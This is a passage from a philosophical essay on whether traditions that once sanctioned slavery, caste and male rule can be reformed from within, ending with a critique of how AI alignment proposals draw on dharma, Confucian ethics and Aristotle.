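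If Anderson is right, outside pressure is less of a problem for the separability claim than it seems, because slaveholders may need pressure before they can apply their own principles honestly. But pressure can also make people accept a conclusion that their principles do not support, and a historian looking only at the outcome could not tell which had happened. It helps to know whether anyone within the tradition had condemned the hierarchy before the pressure began. In the fourth century, Bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked slaveholding itself, asking what price could buy a human being made in the image of God. His sermon shows that a Christian could argue from Christian premises that slavery was wrong. Yet the church went on accepting slavery for another fifteen hundred years, which shows how little such an argument could achieve by itself.

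### Islam: forbidden now, or always wrong?

The Qur'an takes slavery for granted and allows men sexual relations with women they own, but it also praises freeing slaves and prescribes it as atonement for certain wrongs. Classical jurists let Muslims enslave only non-Muslims, mainly captives of war, though slavery could then pass from mother to child. As with Catholicism, most Muslim states abolished slavery late and under foreign pressure, Saudi Arabia in 1962 and Mauritania in 1981. Tunis acted earlier, in 1846. Its ruler, Ahmad Bey, gave the religious scholars two reasons from Islamic law, that many slaves were probably Muslims whom traders had captured illegally and that owners were mistreating their slaves. He also gave a diplomatic reason, that runaways were seeking protection from foreign consuls.

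Jonathan Brown, a historian of Islamic thought, examines how Muslims can justify abolition in *Slavery and Islam* (2019). He sees a difficulty in calling slavery a grave evil at all times and places, because Muslims believe that God permitted it and that Muhammad, whose conduct is their model, owned slaves. Brown therefore does not accept that slavery is intrinsically evil, but he thinks Islamic law gives good grounds for prohibiting it. The law permitted slavery without requiring it, so a government may ban it for the public good. Jurists also taught that God's law aims at freedom, and generally favoured freedom in doubtful cases.

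This justification comes from within the tradition and preserves the authority of its sources, but it might also let a government lift the ban. When Islamic State enslaved Yazidi women in Iraq in 2014, it claimed to be reviving a lawful practice. More than 120 Muslim scholars and leaders replied in an open letter that Muslims had abolished slavery by universal consensus and that reintroducing it was forbidden. Their reply gives Muslims a strong reason to condemn Islamic State, but it does not explain what was wrong with slavery before that consensus existed.

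Kecia Ali, a scholar of Islamic law and ethics, thinks Muslims need to face that question. In *Sexual Ethics and Islam* (2006), she criticises writers who claim that Islam was always meant to abolish slavery, pointing out that the texts accept slavery and that Muslims practised it for over a thousand years. In *Marriage and Slavery in Early Islam* (2010), she argues that slavery also affected how jurists of the eighth to tenth centuries thought about marriage. They used one word, *milk* (ownership or control), for a master's power over his slave and a husband's over his wife. They compared the dower to the price of a slave, and a husband's power to divorce his wife to a master's power to free a slave. They did not think wives were slaves, because a wife kept her own property and could claim support. But the comparison helped them explain why a husband could end the marriage whenever he liked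 and his wife could not.

If Ali is right, Muslims who remove the rules about slavery still have a law of marriage that jurists partly modelled on it. They would need to remodel that law, in Kleingeld's term, and Ali thinks they would have to admit that they are judging inherited rules by their own understanding of justice. Brown shows that Islamic law can forbid slavery without that admission. His argument preserves more of the tradition, but Ali's better explains the belief, common among Muslims today, that slavery would be unjust even if no government had banned it. Christians could reach that belief more easily, since the Gospels do not describe Jesus as a slaveholder.

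### South Korea's family heads

South Korean law used to place every citizen in a family under a head, the *hoju*. When he died, the position passed to his sons before his wife or daughters, so a small boy could become the legal head of his mother. A woman who married moved to her husband's family register, and their children belonged to his family. Women's groups campaigned against these rules for decades, while Confucian organisations defended them as the traditional family system.

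South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled against the family-head system in February 2005. The constitution requires the state to preserve traditional culture, but it also bases marriage and family life on individual dignity and the equality of the sexes. The court held that the constitution protects only traditions compatible with its present values, so custom could not justify the system. The legislature then amended the law, abolishing the position of family head at the start of 2008. Parts of the system came from Japanese colonial law, so opponents could also deny that it was an authentic Korean tradition.

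The court reached its decision without *ren* or *shu*. Confucians later found their own arguments, at least on smaller matters. In 2022 Sungkyunkwan, the main Confucian institution in Korea, which had opposed the reform, told families that they need not fry food for the autumn ancestral rites. Daughters-in-law do much of this cooking. The institution cited a passage in the *Record of Rites* which says that great rites should be simple. The passage is two thousand years old, so it was already in the text throughout the years when women did the frying.

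The ancestral rites and respect for parents that many Koreans associate with Confucianism have outlasted the family head, so the tradition did not depend on him. Much of the inequality also remains. Children still take their father's surname unless the couple agree otherwise when they register their marriage, and the pay gap between men and women is the widest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Confucian ideas are not the only cause of that gap. Yuen (2016), in *Religious/Cultural Ethics as Living Traditions*, cites the philosopher Xinyan Jiang's argument that an ethic of roles will help oppress women wherever people already assume that women are inferior. On this view, changing the law helps, but the ethic can still support inequality while people hold that assumption.

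### Caste without the doctrine

In India, caste exists even in religions whose teachings give it no support. For *Religion in India* (2021), the largest survey on the subject, Pew Research Center interviewed 29,999 adults face to face between November 2019 and March 2020, in a sample meant to represent the whole country. It asked whether they belonged to a Scheduled Caste (the official term for castes that others treated as untouchable), a Scheduled Tribe, an "Other Backward Class" or the "General Category", which includes the upper castes. At least 96 percent of Hindus, Muslims, Christians, Sikhs and Buddhists placed themselves in one of these groups.

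| Religion | Adults interviewed | Belong to a Scheduled Caste | All or most close friends share their caste | Say it is "very important" to stop women marrying outside their caste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 22,975 | 25% | 69% | 64% |
| Muslim | 3,336 | 4% | 76% | 74% |
| Sikh | 1,782 | 47% | 74% | 58% |
| Christian | 1,011 | 33% | 64% | 37% |
| Buddhist | 719 | 89% | 61% | 44% |

The answers about men were similar. Muslims opposed marriage between castes more often than Hindus did, although no Islamic scripture mentions varna. People were more tolerant about neighbours, and 72 percent of those outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes said they would accept one from a Scheduled Caste.

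The figures on caste identity are less informative than they look. Joshi (2021) complains that Pew Research Center defined caste narrowly but interpreted it broadly. The four groups are government categories used to determine who qualifies for reserved jobs and university places, and each contains many castes. A Muslim who chose "General Category" may have meant only that he does not qualify. The questions about marriage are better evidence because they concern a barrier that people want to keep.

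Religion may not explain the differences between the groups either. Only 37 percent of Christians strongly opposed women marrying outside their caste, but the share was the same among all adults in the South, where many Indian Christians live. The Buddhist figure is harder to explain by region. Most Indian Buddhists live in the western state of Maharashtra, and many come from families that followed Ambedkar out of Hinduism. Among Buddhists, 44 percent strongly opposed such marriages for women, compared with 67 percent in western India as a whole and 62 percent of people from Scheduled Castes and Tribes nationwide. This suggests that Ambedkar's movement made some difference, though the Buddhist sample is small and nearly half of it was still strongly opposed.

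The survey complicates both sides of the argument about dharma. If Muslims and Sikhs maintain caste without the doctrine of varna, caste does not seem to need it, which is roughly what Gandhi meant when he said that caste had nothing to do with religion. But a reformer who removed varna from dharma could expect caste to continue much as before. Neither conclusion is certain, because India's religious minorities live among Hindus and many descend from converts who already had a caste. They might not have kept caste in a country where no one had ever believed in varna.

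### Does belief in karma support caste?

Karma could connect religious belief and caste more directly. If people's deeds in past lives determine the caste they are born into, everyone's rank is deserved. In *Ideological Support for the Indian Caste System* (2014), Cotterill, Sidanius and colleagues tested whether this belief predicts support for inequality among 385 students at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi. They measured support by asking about aid to the poor, help and job quotas for lower castes, marriage between castes, and whether higher castes may keep lower ones out of their neighbourhoods.

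Belief in karma correlated moderately (0.32) with opposition to inter-caste marriage and dating, but only weakly (0.12) with opposition to quotas. After the researchers adjusted for prejudice, authoritarian attitudes and a general preference for some groups dominating others, students whose belief in karma was one standard deviation stronger still supported inequality about a third of a standard deviation more.

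But all three questions about karma mentioned caste. One asked students whether their caste reflected their deeds in a past life, and anyone who agrees has accepted a justification of caste. Cotterill and colleagues admit that this wording may have inflated the result. Most students probably rejected the idea, since the average answer was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Jogdand, Khan and Mishra object that the researchers did not check whether the belief was more common in some castes than in others. If only the upper castes believe the doctrine, it may ease their consciences, but it cannot explain why anyone else puts up with caste.

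The study also cannot show that karma causes support for caste, because each student was questioned only once. The paper suggests that people who already want a hierarchy use karma to justify it. If so, someone who stopped believing in karma might find another justification.

In *Victim blaming and belief in karma*, White and Willard studied people in India, Singapore and the United States and found that believers in karma tended to think worse of innocent victims of misfortune. But reminders of karma can also make believers more generous, at least towards people who are poor through no fault of their own. Pew Research Center found that the same share of Hindus and Muslims, 77 percent, believed in karma. Ambedkar's rejection of past-life karma may partly explain why Indian Buddhists oppose marriage between castes less often than Hindus do, but none of these studies tested that.

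## By what standard are the parts worth keeping chosen?

The *Record of Rites* contains both the line about simplicity that Sungkyunkwan used to excuse Korean families from frying food and the rule that a woman follows her father, then her husband and then her son. Both passages are ancient and canonical, so a modern Confucian needs some other reason to keep the first and drop the second.

A reformer could choose by a standard from outside the tradition, such as the equality of women and men. But someone who believes in that equality could have told families to share the cooking without consulting the *Record of Rites*, so the tradition seems redundant. The reformer could instead choose by one of the tradition's own standards, such as *ren*. But Confucians honoured *ren* for two thousand years while wives deferred to their husbands, so it may not provide grounds for condemning the hierarchy.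 Anyone who keeps only parts of a tradition faces this dilemma. Ambedkar openly judged Hinduism by justice and utility, and he eventually left it.

### Criticism from within

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, thought a tradition's own standards were stronger than the dilemma suggests. In his Tanner Lectures on Human Values, which became the book *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), he distinguished philosophers who try to discover a morality, those who invent one, and those who interpret the morality that people around them already have. He preferred interpretation, partly because he thought discovered and invented moralities usually resemble the existing one. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as saying that the good critic stands "a little to the side but not outside".

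Walzer's main example is Amos, a Hebrew prophet of the eighth century BC who accused the rich of selling the poor for a pair of sandals. Amos appealed to a covenant with God that his hearers already claimed to honour. Walzer considered such prophets better models for a critic than Socrates or Plato because they belonged to the society they judged, according to a review of his later book *In God's Shadow* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

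Walzer also expected critics to find something to appeal to. Following Marx and Gramsci, he argued that a ruling class has to present its rule as good for everyone, which commits it to standards it does not meet. For example, a king who claims to protect the poor gives them grounds for complaint when he fails to do so.

Holding the powerful to their own promises has a limit, because they may have promised only to rule kindly. Amos's appeal to the covenant could shame a rich man who sold his poor neighbour, but it did not challenge the rule in Leviticus that let Israelites keep foreigners as slaves. Michael Walzer faced a harder version of this problem in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He held that a society is just if its members live by their shared understandings. He imagined an Indian village whose members all sincerely accepted caste, and concluded that justice could not require a radical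 redesign of the village against their beliefs. He added that if the lower castes were indignant, a critic should look for the principles behind their indignation.

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, thought this left Walzer without an answer when he most needed one. She argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that if the people at the bottom of a hierarchy reject it, there is no shared understanding to appeal to, and if they accept it, their acceptance may be a product of the hierarchy. Her objection is convincing because interpretation can expose hypocrisy, but a hierarchy that everyone has learned to accept involves none.

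### Learning from a rival

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argued that all reasoning belongs to some tradition, so no one can judge a tradition from outside all of them. On this view, a reformer who appeals to liberal equality is borrowing from a rival tradition, which MacIntyre thought could be rational.

For MacIntyre, a tradition is in crisis when it keeps running into problems that it cannot solve by its own standards. To overcome the crisis, its members need new ideas that solve the problems, explain why the tradition could not solve them before, and preserve some continuity with its earlier beliefs. They may learn these ideas from a rival, as Thomas Aquinas did when he joined Aristotle's philosophy to Augustine's theology. If their own tradition cannot recover, they may find that a rival explains its failure better than they can. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality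 and Faith* (2001) describes converting to such a rival as "a movement toward greater intelligibility", not an irrational leap.

This is a useful test for revisions presented as faithful. The Catholic rejection of slavery is continuous with Paul's words about slave and free, but Catholics also need to explain why it came so late. Anderson's account of how power distorts moral judgement could explain the delay. Catholics who say that the popes had always opposed slavery don't learn from the mistake, because they see no delay to explain.

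MacIntyre is less helpful on how the crisis begins. A hierarchy can last for centuries without causing any problem that the tradition's scholars recognise. The jurists who worked out penalties for each varna had many intellectual difficulties to resolve, but the suffering of Shudras was not one of them, and Shudras could not join the discussion. Someone has to make the scholars see the hierarchy as a problem before they can learn from it.

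### Shared norms on different grounds

Another reply is that a tradition may come to accept the outside standard as its own. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with deeply different religions and philosophies could accept the same principles of justice. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which everyone accepts the principles for their own moral reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because faith must be voluntary, and a Kantian because people should govern their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to break it.

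The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to human rights in a 1999 essay. He distinguished a norm from the philosophy that justifies it and the law that enforces it, and argued that people could agree on the norm while disagreeing about the rest. He discussed reformist Buddhists in Thailand who based their support for democracy and human rights on non-violence and each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment, without relying on the Western picture of an individual who holds rights against the state. Taylor expected such an agreement to remain fragile unless people also came to understand one another's reasons.

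Both philosophers show how members of a tradition can accept equality while keeping their own reasons for acting. But Rawls took the idea of free and equal citizens from the public culture of democratic societies, and he did not revise his principles to accommodate doctrines that reject it. A Hindu or a Confucian can contribute a new reason for equality, but Rawls had already decided that they should look for one. An overlapping consensus may make the standard more secure, but it does not explain how people whose tradition lacks that standard could discover it.

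Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar, thought that Muslims would accept human rights only if other Muslims argued for them from Islamic sources. He also thought that exchange with other cultures could help people at home reopen old questions, but that it had to run both ways, because a demand only from the West would discredit local reformers.

An-Na'im's *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990) builds on the work of his teacher, Mahmoud Mohamed Taha, whom the Sudanese government executed in 1985. Classical jurists held that a later passage of the Qur'an can override an earlier one that conflicts with it. The later passages, from Muhammad's years in Medina, include many of the detailed rules about women and non-Muslims. Taha also let one passage override another, but he argued that these rules suited seventh-century society and that the more universal message of the earlier Meccan passages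 should now take precedence.

Taha and An-Na'im gave a religious reason for reversing the jurists' order, that God had postponed the universal message until people were ready for it. But the jurists also had religious reasons for their order, and a belief in equality surely helped the two reformers prefer the reverse. An-Na'im based human rights on reciprocity, treating others as one would like to be treated, and he admitted that religious traditions tend to restrict "others" to their own members. Exchange between cultures can challenge that restriction by bringing in the people left out.

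### What a bare principle lacks

The redundancy objection wrongly assumes that a standard which can reject parts of a tradition could also have produced the rest. Equality counts against fining people according to their varna, but nobody could derive from it the *Mahabharata*'s story of the truthful hermit or a way to mourn a parent.

Walzer argued in *Thick and Thin* (1994) that the simple principles people share come from fuller moralities. He recalled watching people march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once what they meant, since everyone objects to lies and arbitrary arrests, although he and the marchers might have disagreed about health care. If he was right, the shared principles alone would give someone very little to live by. Ramsauer similarly complains that Kant's idea of equal dignity is too thin to oppose racism.

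Besides detail, a tradition can give people motives and practices. Samuel Sharpe's fellow rebels in Jamaica already met as Baptists, so they had somewhere to organise as well as a reason to resist. Children who help look after their grandparents may learn more about care than they would from a principle.

But the same detail, motives and practices also keep hierarchies going. Manu's penances were very detailed, and the devotion that leads families to honour their ancestors also kept daughters-in-law frying food. So although traditions do enrich a bare principle, a reformer still needs to check each addition against the standard.

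### The outside standard has a history too

Liberal equality is a less convincing standard because prominent liberals also supported hierarchies. John Locke, who defended natural liberty, invested in the slave-trading Royal African Company, and the constitution he helped to draft for Carolina gave freemen absolute power over their slaves. John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company for most of his career and wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them. In *Race and the Copernican Turn*, Heikes (2015) argues that readers cannot dismiss such views as personal prejudices, because they bear on central philosophical claims of the period.

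Some critics conclude that liberalism is the wrong standard. Slack (2022), in *Charles W. Mills*, notes that Mills and the Marxist historian Domenico Losurdo both fiercely criticised "racial" liberalism. Mills still chose to rebuild liberalism, but Slack disputes his argument for preferring it to Marxism.

Liberals can judge Manu and Aristotle even though, as a defender of either might point out, every tradition has been complicit in oppression, including their own. Locke's statement that people are naturally free counts against his investments in the slave trade, whereas Aristotle's account of the slave's mind supports the slavery around him. People excluded by a hierarchy are better off with a principle that condemns it, even if the principle's author never applied it.

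However, only similar things can be fairly compared. A liberal who compares the best sentence in the Declaration of Independence with the worst rule in Manu overlooks the egalitarian ideas in the Upanishads and the slave codes once in American law. Equality also has more than one history. Ambedkar said in 1954 that he had taken liberty, equality and fraternity from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution. Liberalism and the older traditions may therefore both need remodelling, though they may not be equally good sources of the standard for doing so.

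### Frederick Douglass reads the Constitution twice

Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and became the best-known Black abolitionist in the United States. At first he followed William Lloyd Garrison, who condemned the US Constitution as a proslavery agreement and refused to vote under it. By 1851 Douglass had publicly declared that the Constitution was against slavery, though its text had not changed since 1804.

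He set out his earlier view in *The Constitution and Slavery*, an essay of March 1849, and defended the later one in *The American Constitution and the Slave*, a speech he gave in Glasgow in 1860. The Constitution did not contain the words "slave" or "slavery", so the dispute was about clauses that most people took to refer to slavery.

| Clause | Douglass in 1849 | Douglass in 1860 |
|---|---|---|
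| A state's seats in Congress depend on its free population plus three-fifths of "all other persons" | "Other persons" means slaves, and slaveholders gain power from them | The words could mean foreigners, and even if they mean slaves, a state gains seats by freeing them |
| Congress may not ban the "importation" of persons before 1808 | The nation protected the slave trade for twenty years | The clause has expired, and the framers expected slavery to die with the trade |
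| A person "held to service or labour" who escapes must go back to whoever is owed the work | The nation agreed to become kidnappers | It covers people under contract, and a slave owes his master nothing |
| The government may suppress insurrections | The army must crush slave revolts | Slavery is itself an insurrection, which a president could end by freeing the slaves |

Douglass's moral standard stayed the same. In *Comments on Gerrit Smith's Address*, also from March 1849, he wrote that he and Smith, a wealthy abolitionist who held the antislavery reading, agreed on how a government ought to treat slavery. He had already granted in February 1849 that the Constitution, read strictly by its letter, was not proslavery. He rejected that way of reading because slaveholders had helped to write the document and everyone had applied it in their favour. If the Constitution had dropped from the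 sky on a country without slavery, he wrote, nobody would have guessed that it sanctioned slavery.

In a letter to Gerrit Smith in January 1851, Douglass conceded that slaveholders were "doubtless right" about the framers' intentions. His disagreement with Smith at this crucial stage was about honesty, not those intentions. He was troubled by whether it was "good morality" to use a legal flaw to give a document the opposite of its intended meaning. By May he had changed his view of which evidence had authority, and he told Smith that reason and conscience bound him to look for the framers' intentions only in the Constitution itself.

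He gave several reasons. In *Change of Opinion Announced*, he credited the writings of Smith, Lysander Spooner and William Goodell. He added that arguing from history and practice had always put him at a disadvantage, and that he saw no reason to accept this disadvantage for slavery's benefit. In Glasgow he argued that the people had adopted the published words, while the framers had debated behind closed doors. He also relied on a rule from an 1805 Supreme Court decision that a legislature must express any intention to infringe rights with "irresistible clearness". If a law had two possible meanings, he said, judges should choose the innocent one.

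That rule matters to the dilemma because it came from inside American law but told judges to favour liberty. Douglass believed in liberty long before he knew the rule. The historian David Blight argues in *Frederick Douglass and the Two Constitutions* that slavery itself taught Douglass to believe in natural rights, years before he studied the founding documents. He then found a legal tradition that let him act on this belief. The Constitution still mattered because it offered votes, offices and courts, which Garrison's followers refused to use although they shared his moral conviction.

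His argument has weak points. Counting three-fifths of the slaves looks like a penalty only when compared with counting all of them. Slaves could not vote, so compared with counting none, the rule gave their masters extra seats. He also claimed that the framers had reworded the fugitive clause so that it would not cover slaves, but the editors of his papers point out that the change he had in mind was to another clause. And his opponent in Glasgow had said that the state conventions understood the fugitive clause as protecting property in slaves, so it is hard to call its meaning a secret.

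Liberty Fund (2017) published an essay on whether Douglass's change of opinion can be taken seriously, given how badly abolitionists needed a new strategy after the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850. Blight thinks the Glasgow speech expressed both belief and strategy. The two are compatible, and Douglass's motives do not settle whether his reading of the Constitution was correct. The Supreme Court rejected the antislavery reading in the Dred Scott case of 1857, when it denied that Black people could be citizens. Slavery ended after a war and a constitutional amendment, so Americans changed the text as well as its interpretation.

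Douglass told his Scottish audience that the same reasoning would require them to discard the Bible, since American slaveholders quoted that too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks misuse alone condemns a text, but it works better for the Constitution than for most traditions. The Constitution is short, lists its purposes in a preamble and includes an amendment procedure. A Hindu reformer has to argue about which texts count and what their purpose is before she can read them as Douglass did. *The Kant and Race Debate* (2023), by Myisha Cherry, applies his example to Kant, whose formulas are at least closer to a written constitution than Manu's code is.

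### Who should judge a revision?

Before Douglass became an interpreter of the Constitution, he was what Finkelman's *Frederick Douglass's Constitution* calls an "object" of it. Many people think that the people a hierarchy ranked lowest have a special right to judge whether a revision has removed it. They know what the hierarchy did to them, they will suffer most if the revision fails, and they have nothing to gain by overlooking what remains.

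Douglass's account of slavery shows what such people can contribute. Lesch (2025), in *Frederick Douglass's Political Theory of the Powerless*, argues that Douglass reversed the usual explanation of why masters thought slaves were less than human. In Douglass's view, masters usually dominated people first and, once used to it, adopted this belief as an excuse. If this is right, a reformer who deletes the false premise about slaves removes the excuse, but the masters keep their power and can find another. A reader of Aristotle could easily miss this, because Aristotle gives the premise first and the slavery second.

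The people at the bottom of a hierarchy can be wrong, though. Lesch reads Douglass as suggesting that slaves may grow used to subjection even while they deny that it is right. People at the bottom may therefore approve of a revision only because they expect nothing better, or because complaining is dangerous. Douglass described a slave named Barney who had to stand silently, hat in hand, while his master accused him of things he had not done.

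People subordinated by a hierarchy also disagree with one another. Charles Lenox Remond and Frederick Douglass were both Black abolitionists, but Remond continued to call the Constitution proslavery, while Douglass read it as antislavery, an interpretation he took in large part from white writers. Both men had standing to judge, so we can't use standing to choose between their views. People with standing to judge one hierarchy also don't thereby gain standing to judge another. In 1869 Douglass supported the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected Black men's right to vote but not women's. Elizabeth Cady Stanton opposed it in the name of women's rights, and insulted Black and immigrant men as she did so.

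Special standing is therefore best understood as a reason to give someone's evidence extra weight, and to give more to complaints than to approval. If a woman from a caste that others treated as untouchable says a reformed dharma still ranks her below her neighbours, the reformer should assume she is right until there is good evidence against it. If she says it no longer does, the reformer should still ask what would have happened to her if she had said otherwise. She has no more authority than anyone else who has inherited the tradition to decide whether the result is still dharma.

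## How have AI proposals used traditions that sanctioned hierarchy?

AI researchers who draw on a tradition also have to decide which parts to keep, and a language model then applies their decision in conversations with people who had no say in it. Several recent proposals draw on dharma, Confucian ethics or Aristotle, but few explain what they did about caste, slavery or the rule of men over women.

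### Where someone chooses

A language model first learns to predict words from an enormous body of text, which the developer can filter or add to. The developer then aligns the model by training it further so that its behaviour fits chosen values. The developer can show it examples of good answers, or have people compare pairs of answers and train the model towards the ones they prefer. A second model can also make the comparisons, following an AI constitution, which is a written list of values and rules. A company that builds a product on the model can also give it standing instructions at the time of use.

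*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) compares training a language model to bringing up a child, who learns to talk first and learns a culture later. A tradition can enter at every stage. The training text probably contains both Manu and Ambedkar, and usually nobody has chosen between them. Raters do choose between answers, but Varshney points out that contractors may withhold pay from raters who do not apply the company's values. Selection from a tradition is clearest when someone writes a constitution or an instruction and decides in a few lines what "dharma" or "virtue" will mean, and that person can then be asked for reasons.

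### A dharma for each context

Varshney, a researcher at IBM, argues that companies behave like colonial powers when they sell access to closed models trained on one supposedly universal set of values. Communities that use these models cannot change the values, which in his view come from Western moral philosophy. The values also take the form of commands, though many peoples have taught morality through stories, dance and ritual.

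His alternative relies on *viśeṣa-dharma*, or particular duties, which he treats as ways of adapting a common duty to its context. A soldier can believe in non-injury and still kill enemy soldiers, and a doctor who believes in truthfulness can lie to spare a patient a shock. In his design, communities start from an open model and train small sets of adjustments to it using LoRA, a method that takes far less computation than retraining the whole model. A shared library stores the adjustments. A controller then selects which ones to apply based on the user's request and a description of the situation, so the same model could follow different norms in a clinic and in a court. He proposes this architecture but reports no test of it.

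Varshney took contextual duty from the tradition and left out varna. He reports the view that Hindu moral philosophy is best ignored because of the oppression of Dalits (people treated as untouchable) and tribal peoples, and because of patriarchal texts such as Manu's code. He admits that his description of Hinduism could be the idyllic kind that critics complain about, and says that his Hinduism is "stuck around 1970", when his parents left India. He answers the critics by quoting the Indian writer Siddhartha, who claims that any dispassionate observer will admit that caste and gender "can today be separated from Hinduism".

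The quotation comes from Siddhartha (2008), in *Open-Source Hinduism*, an essay comparing Hinduism to software that anyone may study and modify. In the version posted online, *Open-source Hinduism* (2009), Siddhartha supports the claim by noting that India has had a Dalit president, a Dalit chief justice, and a Dalit woman, Mayawati, as chief minister of Uttar Pradesh. But he concedes that it is "highly debatable" whether Hinduism contributed to this at all, or whether secularism and Ambedkar's followers deserve most of the credit. Varshney does not mention this concession, though it removes most of the support for the sentence he quotes. Dalits can win high office in a mostly Hindu country even if dharma has not given up caste. Siddhartha also says that Hinduism can be "re-discovered or re-invented", as if these were the same. Only rediscovery would support the separability claim, because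 reinvention is closer to what Ambedkar called conversion.

Siddhartha's better evidence is Basava, a twelfth-century religious leader whose movement rejected caste. In one of Basava's poems, the rich build temples to Shiva while a poor man offers his own body as the shrine, and the poem ends by saying that standing things will fall. Siddhartha suggests that this includes the temple that a lower-caste person may not enter. If Siddhartha is right about the movement, Ambedkar was wrong to say that none of the saints had attacked caste. A reformer could cite Basava as a critic from within, though his example does not show that most Hindus came to agree with him.

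Siddhartha also mentions the theologian Anantanand Rambachan, who is less confident about what a dispassionate observer would see. In *Freedom From Caste*, Rambachan describes hearing a bishop from India denounce Hinduism. His own Hindu community had dropped the most brutal features of caste, and he found it disconcerting to be called an oppressor. He came to realise that the tradition that had given him a sense of his own worth had denied the bishop's worth. Observers who know Hinduism only from communities like his may sincerely report that it has nothing to do with caste.

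Varshney's design does not prevent caste from returning. He defines particular duties as depending on "station" and family, along with skill, relationships and other context. The controller also needs a description of the user's situation, and someone has to decide what goes into it. If it includes caste, the model could advise a sweeper's son and a priest's son to choose different careers, and the system would be working as intended. Manu's fines also depended on context. The design needs a rule about which facts should make no difference to what a person is owed, and Varshney doesn't give one.

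Varshney's partial answer is that values should come from the communities that use the model, especially their marginalised members. This would help where those members can speak freely. But a community that wants its children to marry within their caste could also train adjustments that faithfully reflect its wishes. The common duties might rule out some of these adjustments, but Varshney also allows for particular duties unrelated to the common ones. He also calls it "paternalistic" to argue that models with few controls are too dangerous.

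Varshney's preference for stories creates another difficulty. In the *Mahabharata*, the royal archery teacher Drona refuses to teach Ekalavya, a tribal youth, who then practises in front of a statue of Drona until he is the best archer in the world. Drona demands his right thumb as a fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney retells this to show that open technology is no use to people who cannot afford to run it, and his sympathy is clearly with Ekalavya. Other readers have admired it as an example of a pupil's devotion. Unlike a law code, the story has no offensive clause that an editor could delete, and what a model learned from it would depend heavily on the commentary that came with it.

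### Dharma as staying on topic

Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, built and tested a system based on dharma, a medical assistant called MedGuide-AI. He turned *ahimsa*, or non-injury, into safety, and dharma into keeping to the assistant's proper scope, which means answering medical questions and declining others. A second model scored each answer for safety, scope and helpfulness, and training rewarded the assistant roughly as follows:

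reward = scope factor × (weighted sum of the three scores) − penalty for serious violations

The scope factor is 1 for an answer that stays on medicine and can fall to 0 for one that strays badly, which cancels the answer's scores for safety and helpfulness. One test question combined a persistent cough with a request for help choosing a phone plan. The original model gave advice about the phone plan, while the trained model addressed the cough and politely declined the rest. Across 100 test questions, serious departures from scope fell from 34 to 4 percent. A judge model not used in training rated the trained model's answers 5 percent higher for safety and 7 percent lower for helpfulness.

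Madan gives scope more weight than safety in one part of the paper and less in another, but the formula puts scope above everything for answers that stray badly. Arjuna's particular duty to fight similarly prevails over non-injury in the *Gita*. The rule is harmless in MedGuide-AI because a developer assigned the role to a piece of software for a sensible reason. For the same reason, the results provide no evidence on whether dharma can do without caste. The tradition supplied little more than the score's name, since Madan could have called it "staying on topic" and obtained the same numbers.

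Madan also acknowledges that turning such ideas into rules is bound to oversimplify them, that he has no academic training in religion or philosophy, and that a system for real use should take its principles from a collaborative process instead of one person's interpretation. His discussion of these limits does not mention caste, though a Dalit patient might find "dharma" a strange name for the virtue of keeping to one's assigned work.

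### Confucian values and trained habits

*PICACO* (2025) presents a method for making a model follow several values at once through its instructions, without retraining. One combination of values is meant to represent Confucianism. The paper translates the five Confucian constants, which include *ren* and *li*, into basic human values from a list compiled by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Ren* becomes benevolence. The paper matches *yi*, usually translated as righteousness, with conformity, on the grounds that *yi* requires people to adjust their thoughts and actions to social expectations. The final selection is benevolence, conformity, tradition and security.

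This translation keeps the deference in Confucian ethics and drops the means of objecting to it. Pang-White used righteousness (*yi*) to criticise the role of wife, and a minister who remonstrates with his ruler is not conforming. *PICACO* describes *yi* as more than following rules, but nothing in its final selection reflects this. The selection also omits universalism, which in Schwartz's list covers equality and social justice, and self-direction, which covers choosing one's own goals. It does not rank anyone above anyone else, but it contains little that would lead a model to challenge an existing hierarchy.

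Madan sketches a Confucian tutor, in which *ren* would reward patience and encouragement and *li* would govern how the tutor addresses pupils of different ages. This is a safer use of Confucian roles, because a tutor's authority covers only the lesson. The example also leaves out the family, where Confucian ethics begins and where most of its problems with hierarchy arise.

*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) proposes a different approach for AI agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The agents would acquire stable habits, as people acquire virtues in Aristotle's ethics, instead of only obeying rules or maximising a single score. In one method, agents learn by watching others who behave reasonably well. In another, a developer writes a "virtue prior", a template of how a virtuous agent would tend to act, and the agent loses reward in proportion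 to how far it departs from the template. Earlier researchers tried this in a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, where a heavier penalty made the agent take the honest action more often.

Ghasemi and Crowley also ask how agents could learn "context-sensitive role obligations" inspired by *ren*, and suggest drawing on Daoist and Persian ethics. They do not discuss slavery or patriarchy. But an agent that learns from examples will also learn whom the people in them defer to, and Ghasemi and Crowley expect imperfect examples to teach agents, among other things, to "respect local norms". They would test an agent by checking whether its habits persist when its partners or incentives change. This is a good test of honesty, but an agent that had learned to defer to the men of a household could also pass it. They do, however, want developers to be able to update the prior, and they ask researchers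 to state their value choices openly.

Aristotle's *Politics* has also been a source for AI values. In *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, Hou and Green (2023) propose five values: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They argue that humanity would die out if it valued the opposite of any of these. They cite Aristotle and Confucius, among others, to show that philosophers from different cultures held these values. They call Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas "out-of-date on many issues" but do not say which issues.

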